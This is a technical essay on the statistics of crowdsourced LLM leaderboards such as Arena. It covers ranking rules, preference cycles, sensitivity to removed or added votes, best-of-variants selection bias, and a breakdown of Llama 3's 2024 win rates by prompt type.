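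| | Chains kept in order, Arena | Chains kept in order, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On the balanced SLAM data, the ranking rules produced similar orders. Bradley-Terry had a rank correlation of 0.99 with Glicko and 0.98 with plain win rates. On Arena, with its uneven counts, these correlations fell to 0.81 with Glicko and 0.91 with plain win rates, while the correlation between Bradley-Terry and Elo stayed high at 0.94.

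The paper recommends Glicko for large, uneven datasets such as Arena's, and Bradley-Terry for small datasets and for large, even ones. It advises against Elo, even though Elo had the highest F1 on Arena, because Elo is too sensitive to the step size K and to the order of the votes. Two runs that each averaged over 10,000 random orders of the SLAM votes still placed two models differently.

The case against Elo is convincing, but the case for Glicko on Arena's data is weaker. Glicko kept far fewer chains in order than Bradley-Terry, so the recommendation depends on how well it predicts votes. Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley-Terry's low prediction score partly to its overestimating strong models such as GPT-4-Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. But Bradley-Terry reproduces every model's total number of wins in the data it was fitted to, so it can overestimate GPT-4-Turbo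 against some opponents only by underestimating it against others. If the held-out battles were a random sample, a general overestimate would more likely come from the handling of ties or from the software than from Bradley-Terry itself.

Glicko's other advantage is that it changes well-established ratings only slightly and reports how uncertain new ones are. Bradley-Terry error bars also show that uncertainty, and they don't require assuming that a model's strength changes over time.

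### When the head-to-head winner comes second

The transitivity criterion favours rankings that respect majorities, whatever their size. Bradley-Terry also takes the size into account, and the two can conflict. Suppose that three models have equal battle counts and these win rates:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Opponents beaten | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 2 | 51% |
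| B | 49% | – | 90% | 1 | 69.5% |
| C | 49% | 10% | – | 0 | 29.5% |

A beats both opponents, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. Copeland's rule extends this to a full ranking by counting how many opponents each model beats, which gives the order A, B, C.

Borda's rule puts B first. With ranked ballots, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. Dividing a candidate's points by the number of voters times the number of rivals gives its average win rate, which is 69.5% for B, 51% for A and 29.5% for C.

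When every pair of models has the same number of battles, Bradley-Terry ranks models by average win rate, so it agrees with Borda. The fit puts B 93 points above A and implies that A beats B only 37% of the time, although A won 51% of their battles. Removing C leaves only the battles between A and B, and A then leads by 7 points.

The case for the Condorcet winner is that a majority would object to any other choice. A company that replaced A with B would disappoint 51% of its users and please 49%, and it wouldn't matter to them how either model does against C.

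*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) provides another argument for looking at majorities. A vote close to 50% may mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few people notice. If C makes obvious mistakes that B avoids, while A's advantage over both is subtle, then the 90% reflects how visible the difference is, and A is the best. Xing constructs a similar example in which every majority favours the better option but Bradley-Terry still ranks the second-best first. The votes alone can't show whether a near-even result comes from a difference that few people notice.

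Copeland's rule ranks all the models even when there is no Condorcet winner. However, it treats a 51% win rate the same as a 90% one, so a few votes in a close matchup can change a model's score by a full point. It also often produces ties, because a model's score is the number of opponents it beats.

Borda's rule is appropriate when the alternative is unknown. If a user sees one answer from B and one from a randomly chosen rival, B's answer will win 69.5% of the time, while A's would win only 51%. Borda is also much less sensitive to chance. With 1,000 votes per pair, B's lead in average win rate is 18.5 points with a standard error of 1.8. Each of A's leads is 1 point with a standard error of 1.6, so there is little more than an even chance that A truly beats both opponents. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes counting rules such as Borda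 as fast and robust, but notes that they ignore indirect comparisons, which Bradley-Terry uses.

### The ranking depends on which models are listed

A model's average win rate depends on its opponents, so adding a model to the list can reverse the order of two others without any new votes between them. Suppose a fourth model, D, joins the example and loses to A 90% of the time but to B only 51%. A's average rises to 64% and B's falls to 63.3%, putting A ahead of B.

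A company that owned B could respond by adding a near-copy of C. B would beat the copy 90% of the time and A would beat it only 51% of the time, so B's average would rise to 70% and A's would fall to 60.75%. A remains the Condorcet winner after each of these additions because it still beats every other model on the list. Lower positions under Copeland's rule can change, however, because the rule ranks models by how many others on the list they beat.

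Bradley-Terry scores can show this effect when they are fitted to votes that don't fit the model, as in the example. The model is supposed to be immune because, as Fang and colleagues explain, it belongs to a family in which the relative chance of choosing one option over another doesn't depend on what else is available. But that property describes the model's probabilities when the model is correct.

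Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B and B beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the higher of the other two win rates. The example violates this property, called strong stochastic transitivity, because A beats C only 51% of the time instead of at least 90%.

Real Arena votes seem to contain few conflicts this severe. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applies Copeland's rule and several other majority-based rules to 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models, and the results mostly agree with the Elo ranking. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that GPT-4 beat every other model in a selection from Arena, making it the Condorcet winner, although the full matrix didn't fit a single order. All the rules are likely to put a model first when it is clearly ahead, so the choice of rule matters most when the leaders are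 close, as they were in November 2026.

### How groups with consistent preferences create a cycle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three equally large groups of voters have these preferences:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison has a two-thirds majority, and together they form a cycle. Every model has an average win rate of 50% and beats one opponent, so Borda, Copeland and Bradley-Terry all give a three-way tie. Bradley-Terry also predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although the actual win rates are 67% and 33%.

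Conditioning on the group removes the cycle. Each of the three subset matrices has a perfectly clear order, and the pooled matrix hides all of them. The groups could equally be kinds of prompt, with A best at one kind, B at another and C at a third. Fang and colleagues describe a mixture model for such data, in which each hidden group h has its own Bradley-Terry scores and a share w_h of the votes:

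P(i beats j) = sum over groups of w_h / (1 + e^(−(ξ_i,h − ξ_j,h)))

The cycle also depends on the sizes of the groups. If group 1 grows to more than half the voters, A beats both B and C, and the cycle disappears even though nobody has changed their mind. A cycle on a voting site could therefore appear or disappear as the mix of visitors or prompts changes.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if at least three people each rank the possible answers to a prompt, with rankings drawn from a random model, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of answers grows. The result concerns answers rather than AI models, and one cycle among thousands of answers is enough to satisfy it, so it gives no estimate of how common cycles are in Arena's matrix.

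Language models also produce cycles when they make the choices themselves. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains such cycles as a mixture of several consistent orders, much like the three groups. Those results cover only the language models tested, so they can't show whether human votes contain cycles.

### Do human votes contain more cycles than chance?

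Chance alone produces many cycles in a win-rate matrix. If three models are equally good, the majority in each of the three pairings is a coin flip, and two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a quarter of such trios will look cyclic.

Daynauth and colleagues found 393 three-model cycles in the Arena data (1.3% of the 29,260 possible trios) and 19 in the SLAM data (11.5% of 165). Using a test from 1940, they showed that both percentages are far below the 25% expected from coin flips, and concluded that the inconsistencies were statistically insignificant. But the test only shows that the votes aren't random, not whether there are more cycles than sampling error would create if the models had a true order. SLAM has about 52 votes per pair, which gives each win rate a standard error of 7 percentage points, so many of its 19 cycles could be due to sampling error.

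It is also difficult to prove that there are no cycles. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests start by assuming the majorities are consistent, so failing to find a violation shows only that the evidence against consistency is too weak. Toyoda's test instead assumes an inconsistency until the votes rule one out.

Ruling out a cycle can take many votes, as the example of A, B and C shows. Its majorities are consistent, but slightly more votes for C against A would create a cycle. With 1,000 votes per pair, Toyoda's test statistic is 0.4. It must exceed 4.23 to rule out a cycle at the usual 5% level, which would take about 10,600 votes per pair. The test also requires the same number of votes for every pair, so it can't yet handle Arena's uneven data.

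The best available measurement comes from Xing, who used a public dataset of 57,477 Arena battles. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The method uses the logarithm of the win odds for each pair. If one score per model fully explains the win odds, these logarithms add up to zero around any loop of models. The cyclic part is the part of the logarithms that no set of scores can reproduce.

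The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total variation. To find out how much of this could be noise, Xing generated 2,000 artificial datasets from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, with the same number of votes per pair. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in these datasets and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. The votes contain more cyclic structure than chance would produce, but not much more. By the same measure, the cyclic part is 33% in the example where A beats B and C by 51%, and 100% in the example with three groups.

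A cyclic part in this sense doesn't require an actual cycle of majorities. For example, A is the Condorcet winner in the 33% case. The measurement is evidence that one score per model is not quite enough, but it doesn't show how many real cycles Arena's matrix contains.

The finding also depends on how ties are counted. When Xing counted them as half-wins, the probability of such a result by chance rose from 0.8% to 6%, and including pairs with few votes raised it further. Half-wins pull every win rate towards 50%, which may hide a weak pattern.

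Differences in how closely voters pay attention could produce the cyclic part, as Xing's theory predicts, but so could a mixture of voters or prompts. If mixing different kinds of prompt were the whole explanation, the excess over noise should disappear within each kind. It did on mathematical prompts, but on coding prompts the cyclic part was 8.1%, against 4.5% expected from noise. With so few votes, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

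## How a ranking changes when votes are removed, added or unevenly collected

Even with a fixed ranking rule, the order of the models depends on which votes the platform has. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that deleting two votes from the 57,477 Arena battles that Xing searched for cycles was enough to change which model ranked first.

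### Finding the most influential votes

There are 1.65 billion ways to delete two votes out of 57,477, so refitting the ratings for each is impractical. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the effect of every vote from a single fit. They give each vote a weight of 1 and calculate how quickly the gap between two models' scores would change if that weight fell towards 0. Deleting vote n changes the gap between models i and j by about

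−(e_i − e_j)ᵀ H⁻¹ x_n (y_n − p_n)

Here y_n is 1 if the first model in the battle won and 0 if it lost, and p_n is the fitted probability that the first model wins. The vector x_n has 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all others, while e_i has 1 for model i and 0 for all others. The matrix H is the sum of p_n(1 − p_n) x_n x_nᵀ over all votes, and it measures how much information the votes contain about each score.

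The last factor, y_n − p_n, measures how surprising the result was. If a strong model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, the factor is 0.05 when it wins and −0.95 when it loses, so the upset has 19 times the influence of the expected result.

The method sorts the votes by influence, deletes the top few and refits the ratings exactly. It starts with the models whose scores are closest, and takes under three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes. The refit confirms every change of rank that the method reports. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes that matter only in combination, so the number of votes it reports is an upper limit on the number that must be removed to change the ranking.

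Both of the deleted Arena votes were losses by the January 2024 version of GPT-4 to much weaker models. One prompt asked how to package Python classes, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. GPT-5.1 judged GPT-4's answer clearly better both times. Deleting the two votes moves the January version above the November 2023 version. The paper contradicts itself on which version led at first, but deleting a model's losses can only help it. The votes may have been mistakes, but deleting only surprising losses would favour strong models, which presumably have some undeserved wins too.

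Deleting two votes barely changes a rating. If a model has 4,000 battles and p(1 − p) averages 0.2, where p is its predicted chance of winning each battle, deleting a loss in a battle it had a 95% chance of winning raises its score by about 0.95/800 in log-odds, or 0.2 rating points. The two versions of GPT-4 that swapped places after two deletions must therefore have been practically tied. When Huang and colleagues first removed all the battles of the second-placed model, it took 38 more deletions to change the leader.

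The researchers repeated the test on other datasets. They also applied it to Arena's interval-based ranks, where they counted any change in the group of models that share first place.

| Dataset | Votes | Deletions that change first place | Deletions that change the interval-based first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Arena, questions about images | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
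| Arena, web search | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

### Why a narrow interval doesn't prevent this

Confidence intervals describe what happens when votes vary at random. Huang and colleagues did 100 runs on each dataset, deleting a random 1% of the data in each run. The leader stayed first in every run on every dataset except the Arena text data, where it stayed first in 77% of the runs.

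A lead can hold up when votes are removed at random and still depend on a small share of the votes. Suppose A wins 5,200 of 10,000 decisive battles against B. The standard error is 0.5 percentage points, so A's 52% is four standard errors above an even split. Deleting 401 votes at random would leave A close to 52%, but deleting 401 of A's wins would put B ahead by 4,800 to 4,799.

A lead of z standard errors over n battles is about z√n votes, or a share of z/√n. With a million battles, a lead of four standard errors is 4,000 votes, or 0.4%. In a large dataset, a very small lead can therefore be statistically significant, and deleting a very small share of the votes is enough to reverse it.

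This makes percentages a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes. In a two-model contest, reversing a lead of two standard errors requires removing 3.5% of the votes if there are 3,355, but only 0.8% if there are 57,477. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it has expert judges and carefully designed questions, but its small size and the fact that it covers only six models could explain much of the difference. Their two sports datasets show a similar pattern. Changing first place required removing 2.2% of 278 tennis matches but only 0.015% of 109,892 basketball games.

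When voting is honest, the missing votes are unlikely to be exactly those whose loss would most reduce a model's lead, so the confidence interval is usually a better guide to whether the lead is real. That worst case matters more when someone chooses which votes to count, even for good reasons. For example, Arena began applying its quality filters to votes more consistently in January 2026 and reported only minimal changes in rank.

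### Adding and reversing votes

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the calculation to added and reversed votes. Adding a vote moves the scores in the opposite direction from deleting it, and reversing a vote is the same as deleting it and adding one with the opposite result. If a battle was expected to be even, reversing its result moves the scores twice as far as deleting it.

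On the 57,477 Arena votes, the method changed first place with five deletions, nine additions or three reversals. Nine additions were enough even when the higher-rated model won every added battle, though real voters would sometimes choose the other one. These numbers, too, are upper limits on the fewest changes needed. For web development, the method needed 179 deletions, but Huang and colleagues had found a set of 18.

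More votes have to change if the overtaking model's whole interval must end up above the other model's. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that this requirement raised the number of deletions needed to swap 22nd and 23rd place in the Arena data from 2 to 19, and the number of reversals from 1 to 12. Across all the datasets, it took about 13 times as many changes on average.

The ranking as a whole is much more stable than any single position in it. Reversing 30 well-chosen votes lowered Kendall's τ between the old and new Arena rankings only to about 0.985, meaning about 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. The same calculation can help a platform decide which battles to collect. Adding 25 well-chosen battles reduced the researchers' measure of total uncertainty by about 1%, while adding random battles slightly increased it.

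### Deliberate manipulation

People who want to promote a model can add votes for it. Huang and colleagues cite one study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Arena's ranking, and another in which attackers could tell which model had written an anonymous answer. Careless votes seem to do less harm per vote. In a third study, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

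Platforms can make mass voting harder, look for suspicious patterns and delay publication so that staff can investigate. LMArena's May 2025 policy lists bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each IP address and delayed updates (LMArena, 2025). Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This filter may exclude honest people with unusual tastes.

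### Publishing the best of several scores

A company can also gain an advantage without changing any votes, by choosing which results become public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied this practice using data on 2 million Arena battles, 243 models and 42 providers. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks.

The researchers recorded battles from January to March 2025 and asked anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private models from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. The counts are approximate because models can misidentify themselves. A company could see how each private variant scored, release the best one and leave the other scores unpublished.

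This inflates ratings even if all the variants are identical. Suppose each one's measured rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 6 points, which is roughly what 3,000 votes give. The errors average zero, but the largest of several is usually positive:

| Identical variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 3 points |
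| 10 | 9 points |
| 27 | 12 points |
| 50 | 13 points |

Real variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is genuine. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 8 points and the measurement error has one of 6, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(8² + 6²) = 10 points. The best of the ten then scores about 15 points above the average. About 10 of those points (8²/10², or 64%) reflect a better model, and the other 5 or so are luck.

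Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger gain. Their paper gives it as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending Arena, argues that this result depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores vary, and that it mixes luck with real differences between models. The note argues that finding the best model is part of a benchmark's job. Arena simulated only the effect of luck and found a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, close to the table's 13.

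Arena's estimate of the size of the bias is therefore more convincing, but 11 points still matter when the leaders are close. In November 2026, the gap between first and second place was 7 points.

Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the intervals overlapped, and the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But a company that publishes the higher score benefits from chance, which is how the bias arises. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance alone.

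The bias shrinks as new votes come in after release. If Arena pools old and new votes, an excess of 12 points after 3,000 votes falls to about 7 after another 2,000 and to about 1 after another 27,000. Counting only votes cast after the release would remove the bias immediately but widen the error bars.

In its first public response, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that this didn't address companies choosing which model to release based on its score. Publishing only that score also hides how many attempts the company needed.

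### Unequal shares of the battles

Arena shows some models more often than others. Singh and colleagues found that the most frequently shown models from OpenAI and Google appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the maximum for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors. More battles make a rating more precise but don't in themselves raise it. Arena also weights the votes to correct for unequal pairing.

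Frequent appearances also give companies more data, because a company that runs its own model on Arena sees every prompt the model receives. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Arena objected that the paper put the share of open models at only 8.8%, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The paper estimated 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, or 38.6% in total.

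To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model with different shares of it. They tested them on 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate against a Llama model was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. The paper reports a gain of up to 112%, which is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena rightly replied that testing on a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is different from being rated on Arena, so the experiment doesn't show how much a rating would rise. It does suggest that companies can train for the kind of prompt Arena's visitors write. Exact copies of 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again in January 2025.

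### Retired models and weak links

By April 2025, Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 89% of open-source models, 88% of open-weight models and 80% of proprietary ones.

After a model is retired, its results still reflect the older mix of prompts it was tested on. In one of Singh and colleagues' simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If D is retired while most battles are of the first kind, B's many wins over D stay in the data even after the second kind becomes more common.

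Retirement can also leave groups of models with few battles between them. For two evenly matched models with n decisive battles, the rating gap has a standard error of about 348/√n points. Suppose A has 1,000 battles against B, B has 50 against C, and C has 1,000 against D. If there are no other battles, the variances add up along the chain:

√(11² + 49² + 11²) ≈ 52 points

Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the 50 battles between B and C. With a million battles in each of the other two pairs, the standard error would still be 49 points. If there are no battles between the two groups, any rating gap between them fits the votes equally well. If one group wins every battle against the other, a larger gap always fits better, so the ratings have no finite solution. Weighting can't fix either case, because the votes needed to determine the gap are missing.

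Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The ranking from a well-connected set of battles matched the true order, but the ranking from a sparse set misplaced four models. The simulation shows that sparse comparisons can distort a ranking, but not that Arena's data had become that sparse. In the larger Arena dataset that Ameli and colleagues analysed, 42% of all possible model pairs had votes.

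Removing a model's existing votes has a more visible effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the 6.2% of the 57,477 battles that involved the most influential model, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places.

### Arena's later rules and its business

Arena denied having an unstated policy, noting that LMSYS (2024) had announced "preview testing" of new models in March 2024. But it also promised to say explicitly that companies could test several variants, and did so in its May 2025 policy. Under that policy, if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score was marked as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In the same policy, Arena promised to publish a list of retired models and, from July 2025, every vote behind the leaderboard.

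In September 2025, Arena extended the warning to every model it had tested anonymously before release, now under the label "preliminary". Other rules became vaguer. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena requires "enough" fresh votes instead of 2,000 and promises only "portions" of the data. The October 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps both phrases. Under this version, Arena still allows several private variants and shares their results only with the company, although Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of variants, for example to three at a time.

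Arena now sells evaluations to companies whose models it ranks. When it became a company in April 2025, it promised that its leaderboard would "never be biased towards (or against) any provider", according to Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. That September, it launched a paid service for "enterprises, model labs, and developers". TestingCatalog's *LMArena launches AI Evaluations for enterprises and teams* reported that the company had committed to evaluating all models by the same method. The service's annualised revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, according to Constantin.

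None of these reports alleges that paying customers receive better ratings. But Arena has a commercial reason to keep rules its customers like, including private testing, and outsiders can't fully recompute the leaderboard because Arena releases only some of the votes.

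## Llama 3 in 2024: win rates by type and difficulty of prompt

Two models can have the same rating and still be good at different things. In April 2024, Meta released Llama 3 70B, whose weights anyone can download. Within weeks it was near the top of Arena's English leaderboard, level with models that beat it on standard tests of knowledge. In May 2024, *What's up with Llama 3?*, an analysis by Arena's organisers at LMSYS, split the model's battles by topic, difficulty and tone to find out why.

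### Level with five rivals

The analysis covered battles against five leading models. The standard errors below follow from the published counts.

| Opponent | Battles | Decisive votes | Llama 3's win rate | Standard error | Win rate without duplicate prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,959 | 1,328 | 51.3% | 1.4 points | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 526 | 349 | 50.7% | 2.7 points | 52.1% |
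| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2,413 | 1,620 | 50.1% | 1.2 points | 49.5% |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | 1,271 | 881 | 48.6% | 1.7 points | 49.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 2,097 | 1,437 | 47.7% | 1.3 points | 47.7% |

All five win rates are within two standard errors of 50%. Combined, they give 2,783 wins in 5,615 decisive votes, or 49.6%, with a standard error of 0.7 points. The differences between the five are also no larger than chance would produce, so this row of the matrix does not show where Llama 3 was strong or weak.

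A few popular prompts or a few busy voters could have produced the even result. LMSYS used approximate text matching and found that about 9% of the prompts were duplicates. Removing them left the pooled win rate at 49.6%. The win rate changed most against the November version of GPT-4, where LMSYS dropped only 42 votes. Later that month, Arena began to limit each of its roughly 1,000 most common prompts, mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences, which removed 8.6% of all votes (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*).

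To check whether a few very active voters had skewed Llama 3's win rate, LMSYS calculated a win rate for each voter and averaged these with equal weight. If one person votes for a model 60 times, and 40 others vote once each and split evenly, the ordinary win rate is 80% but the per-voter average is 51%. For Llama 3, the ordinary win rate was 54.1% and the per-voter average was 54.3%, counting ties as half-wins in battles against all opponents between April 24 and May 1. The 7,591 voters cast 12,719 votes, and the most active cast 65, so reversing all of that person's votes would have changed the ordinary win rate by at most about half a percentage point. This check cannot detect one person voting under many identities.

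By the same measure, Claude 3 Opus had a win rate of 0.619, although Llama 3 narrowly led in their direct battles. Llama 3 had presumably faced stronger opponents.

### Topics

LMSYS had Llama 3 sort the prompts into topics, using a list from the AI company Reka. Llama 3's win rate was high for brainstorming and writing and low for mathematics, coding and translation.

Llama 3's win rate was highest in data processing, but that topic had only 19 examples, and LMSYS called the result inconclusive. If Llama 3's true win rate there were 50%, it would still win at least 13 of 19 votes (68%) about one time in twelve. Topics with few battles therefore tend to land at the top and bottom of any list sorted by win rate. The chart marked topics with fewer than 50 battles.

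Labelling errors make the differences between topics look smaller. Suppose Llama 3 wins 60% of battles on writing and 40% on mathematics, and the two topics are equally common. If the labelling model assigns a tenth of each topic's battles to the other topic, the measured win rates will be 58% and 42%. The true differences between topics may therefore be somewhat larger than the chart shows, at least for topics with plenty of votes.

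### Seven criteria for a hard prompt

Next, LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo answer seven yes-or-no questions about each prompt: whether it asks for a specific output, covers a specialist domain, has several components or levels of reasoning, requires problem-solving, requires creativity, requires technical accuracy, and relates to a real-world application. Each "yes" adds a point, so a prompt scores from 0 to 7. In examples that Li and colleagues published, "what is cake" scores 1, and a request for a hydroponic nutrient solution for lettuce, with precise amounts, scores 6.

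The criteria came from a method for picking benchmark prompts out of Arena's data, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). There is some evidence that the score tracks difficulty. Dunlap's doctoral dissertation, *So What's the Vibe?* (2026), reports a test on three pairs of models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, with 50 prompts at each score. Win rates separated the models in each pair more clearly as the score rose.

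Llama 3's win rate fell as the difficulty score rose. LMSYS described the drop as "from a high 50% win rate to a low 40% win rate", which could mean from 50% to 40% or from the high 50s to the low 40s. The overall win rate of 49.6% helps narrow this down. About 27% of prompts in a sample of 3,500 battles were hard. If Llama 3 won 42% of battles on those, it must have won about 52% on the rest, although its win rate on the easiest prompts could have been higher.

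That makes the gap between hard prompts and the rest about 10 points. LMSYS scored 1,000 battles for this comparison. If a third were ties and 27% of the remaining battles had hard prompts, the gap would have a standard error of 4.4 points. The gap is probably not due to chance, but its true size could be between about 1 and 19 points.

A much larger analysis showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues had Llama 3 70B score more than a million Arena prompts on the seven criteria, then built a separate leaderboard from those scoring 6 or 7, about a fifth of the total. On the hard English prompts, Claude 3 Opus overtook Llama 3 70B. The smaller Llama 3 8B was level with an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but fell well behind it on the hard ones.

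It is less clear whether the score identifies prompts that are hard for a language model. *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, suggests that the category contains prompts that "present as hard". One of the published examples, a request to integrate exp(−x²) from minus to plus infinity, supports this. It scores 6, but the solution is in many textbooks, so a model may have memorised it.

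The score also adds up criteria that affect Llama 3's win rate differently, and two prompts that each score 3 may meet entirely different criteria. Creativity counts towards difficulty just as technical accuracy does, yet Llama 3 was strong on creative prompts.

### How a decision tree finds subsets

A decision tree keeps the criteria separate. It splits the battles by whether the prompt meets one criterion, then splits each group by another, and so on. At each step, the algorithm picks the criterion that best separates wins from losses.

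A common way to measure this starts from the quantity 2p(1 − p), where p is the win rate in a group. It is largest at 50% and zero when every vote went the same way. The algorithm chooses the split that reduces the average of this quantity the most. If a share s of the battles meets a criterion, and the win rates with and without it are p₁ and p₂, the reduction is

2 × s(1 − s) × (p₁ − p₂)²

The reduction depends on both the gap in win rates and the sizes of the groups. The tree uses a criterion that half the prompts meet, with a gap of 8 points, over one that a tenth of them meet, with a gap of 12 points, because the first gives a reduction of 0.0032 and the second only 0.0026.

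For Llama 3, the decision tree split first on specificity, meaning whether the prompt asks for a specific output. LMSYS took this as support for the finding that Llama 3 was better at open-ended tasks. But the first criterion in a tree need not have the largest gap in win rates, because a rare criterion needs a larger gap than a common one to be chosen first. In the million prompts that Li and colleagues labelled, specificity was among the most common criteria, while problem-solving and complexity were relatively rare.

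Further down the tree, Llama 3 won about 60% of battles on open-ended creative prompts, such as a request for the first chapter of a novel. It did worse on closed reasoning questions with no real-world application, mostly logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. A model that wins 60% of battles in one group and well under half in another can easily win about half overall.

### Subsets chosen after looking at the votes

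The 60% is probably too high, because the tree selected this subset for its unusual win rate. Three criteria can be picked from seven in 35 ways, and each set of three has eight combinations of answers, which makes 280 possible subsets. Some will have high win rates by luck, just as the best of several identical model variants gets an inflated rating. A decision tree exaggerates differences more than a choice among fixed groups does, because it sets the boundaries to make the groups differ.

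If the subsets' true win rates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 50%, a model that wins 60% of 100 votes in one subset has an expected win rate of only 55% on new votes there. If the 60% came from 1,000 votes, the expected rate would be about 59%.

The usual remedy is to build the tree on one part of the votes and calculate the win rates on the rest, which played no role in choosing the subsets. LMSYS did not report doing this. The 60% figure depends on the tree, but the general conclusion that Llama 3 was stronger on open-ended prompts does not, since the topic labels and the larger hard-prompt leaderboard also support it.

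### Friendlier when it won

LMSYS also examined whether people liked Llama 3's manner. GPT-3.5 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for positivity, friendliness and conversational tone, and LMSYS treated exclamation marks as a sign of excitement. Llama 3's answers usually showed more of each quality than its opponent's. They also showed slightly more of all four in the battles it won than in those it lost.

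This compares how often Llama 3 was friendlier given that it won or lost. A developer would want to know how often it won given that it was friendlier. The two can be very different, as these invented numbers show:

| | Llama 3 friendlier | Llama 3 not friendlier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Lost | 280 | 220 | 500 |

Llama 3 was friendlier in 60% of its wins, but it won only 300 of the 580 battles in which it was friendlier, or 52%. If it had also been friendlier in 70% of its losses, it would have won just 46% of the battles in which it was friendlier. The share among wins therefore means little without the share among losses. The two combine as

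win odds when friendlier = overall win odds × (share friendlier among wins / share friendlier among losses)

In the table, that is 1 × 0.60/0.56 = 1.07, which again gives 52%.

Later data suggest a similarly small effect across Arena. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to compare the answers in 10,000 English battles from the summer of 2024. A trait's "strength" is the share of battles in which the answers differ on that trait, multiplied by (2 × the trait's win rate − 1). Friendlier tone had a strength of 0.02, and the answers differed on it in 36% of battles, so the friendlier answer won about 53% of those battles. More structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, and the answers differed on it in 71% of battles, which implies a win rate of about 62%.

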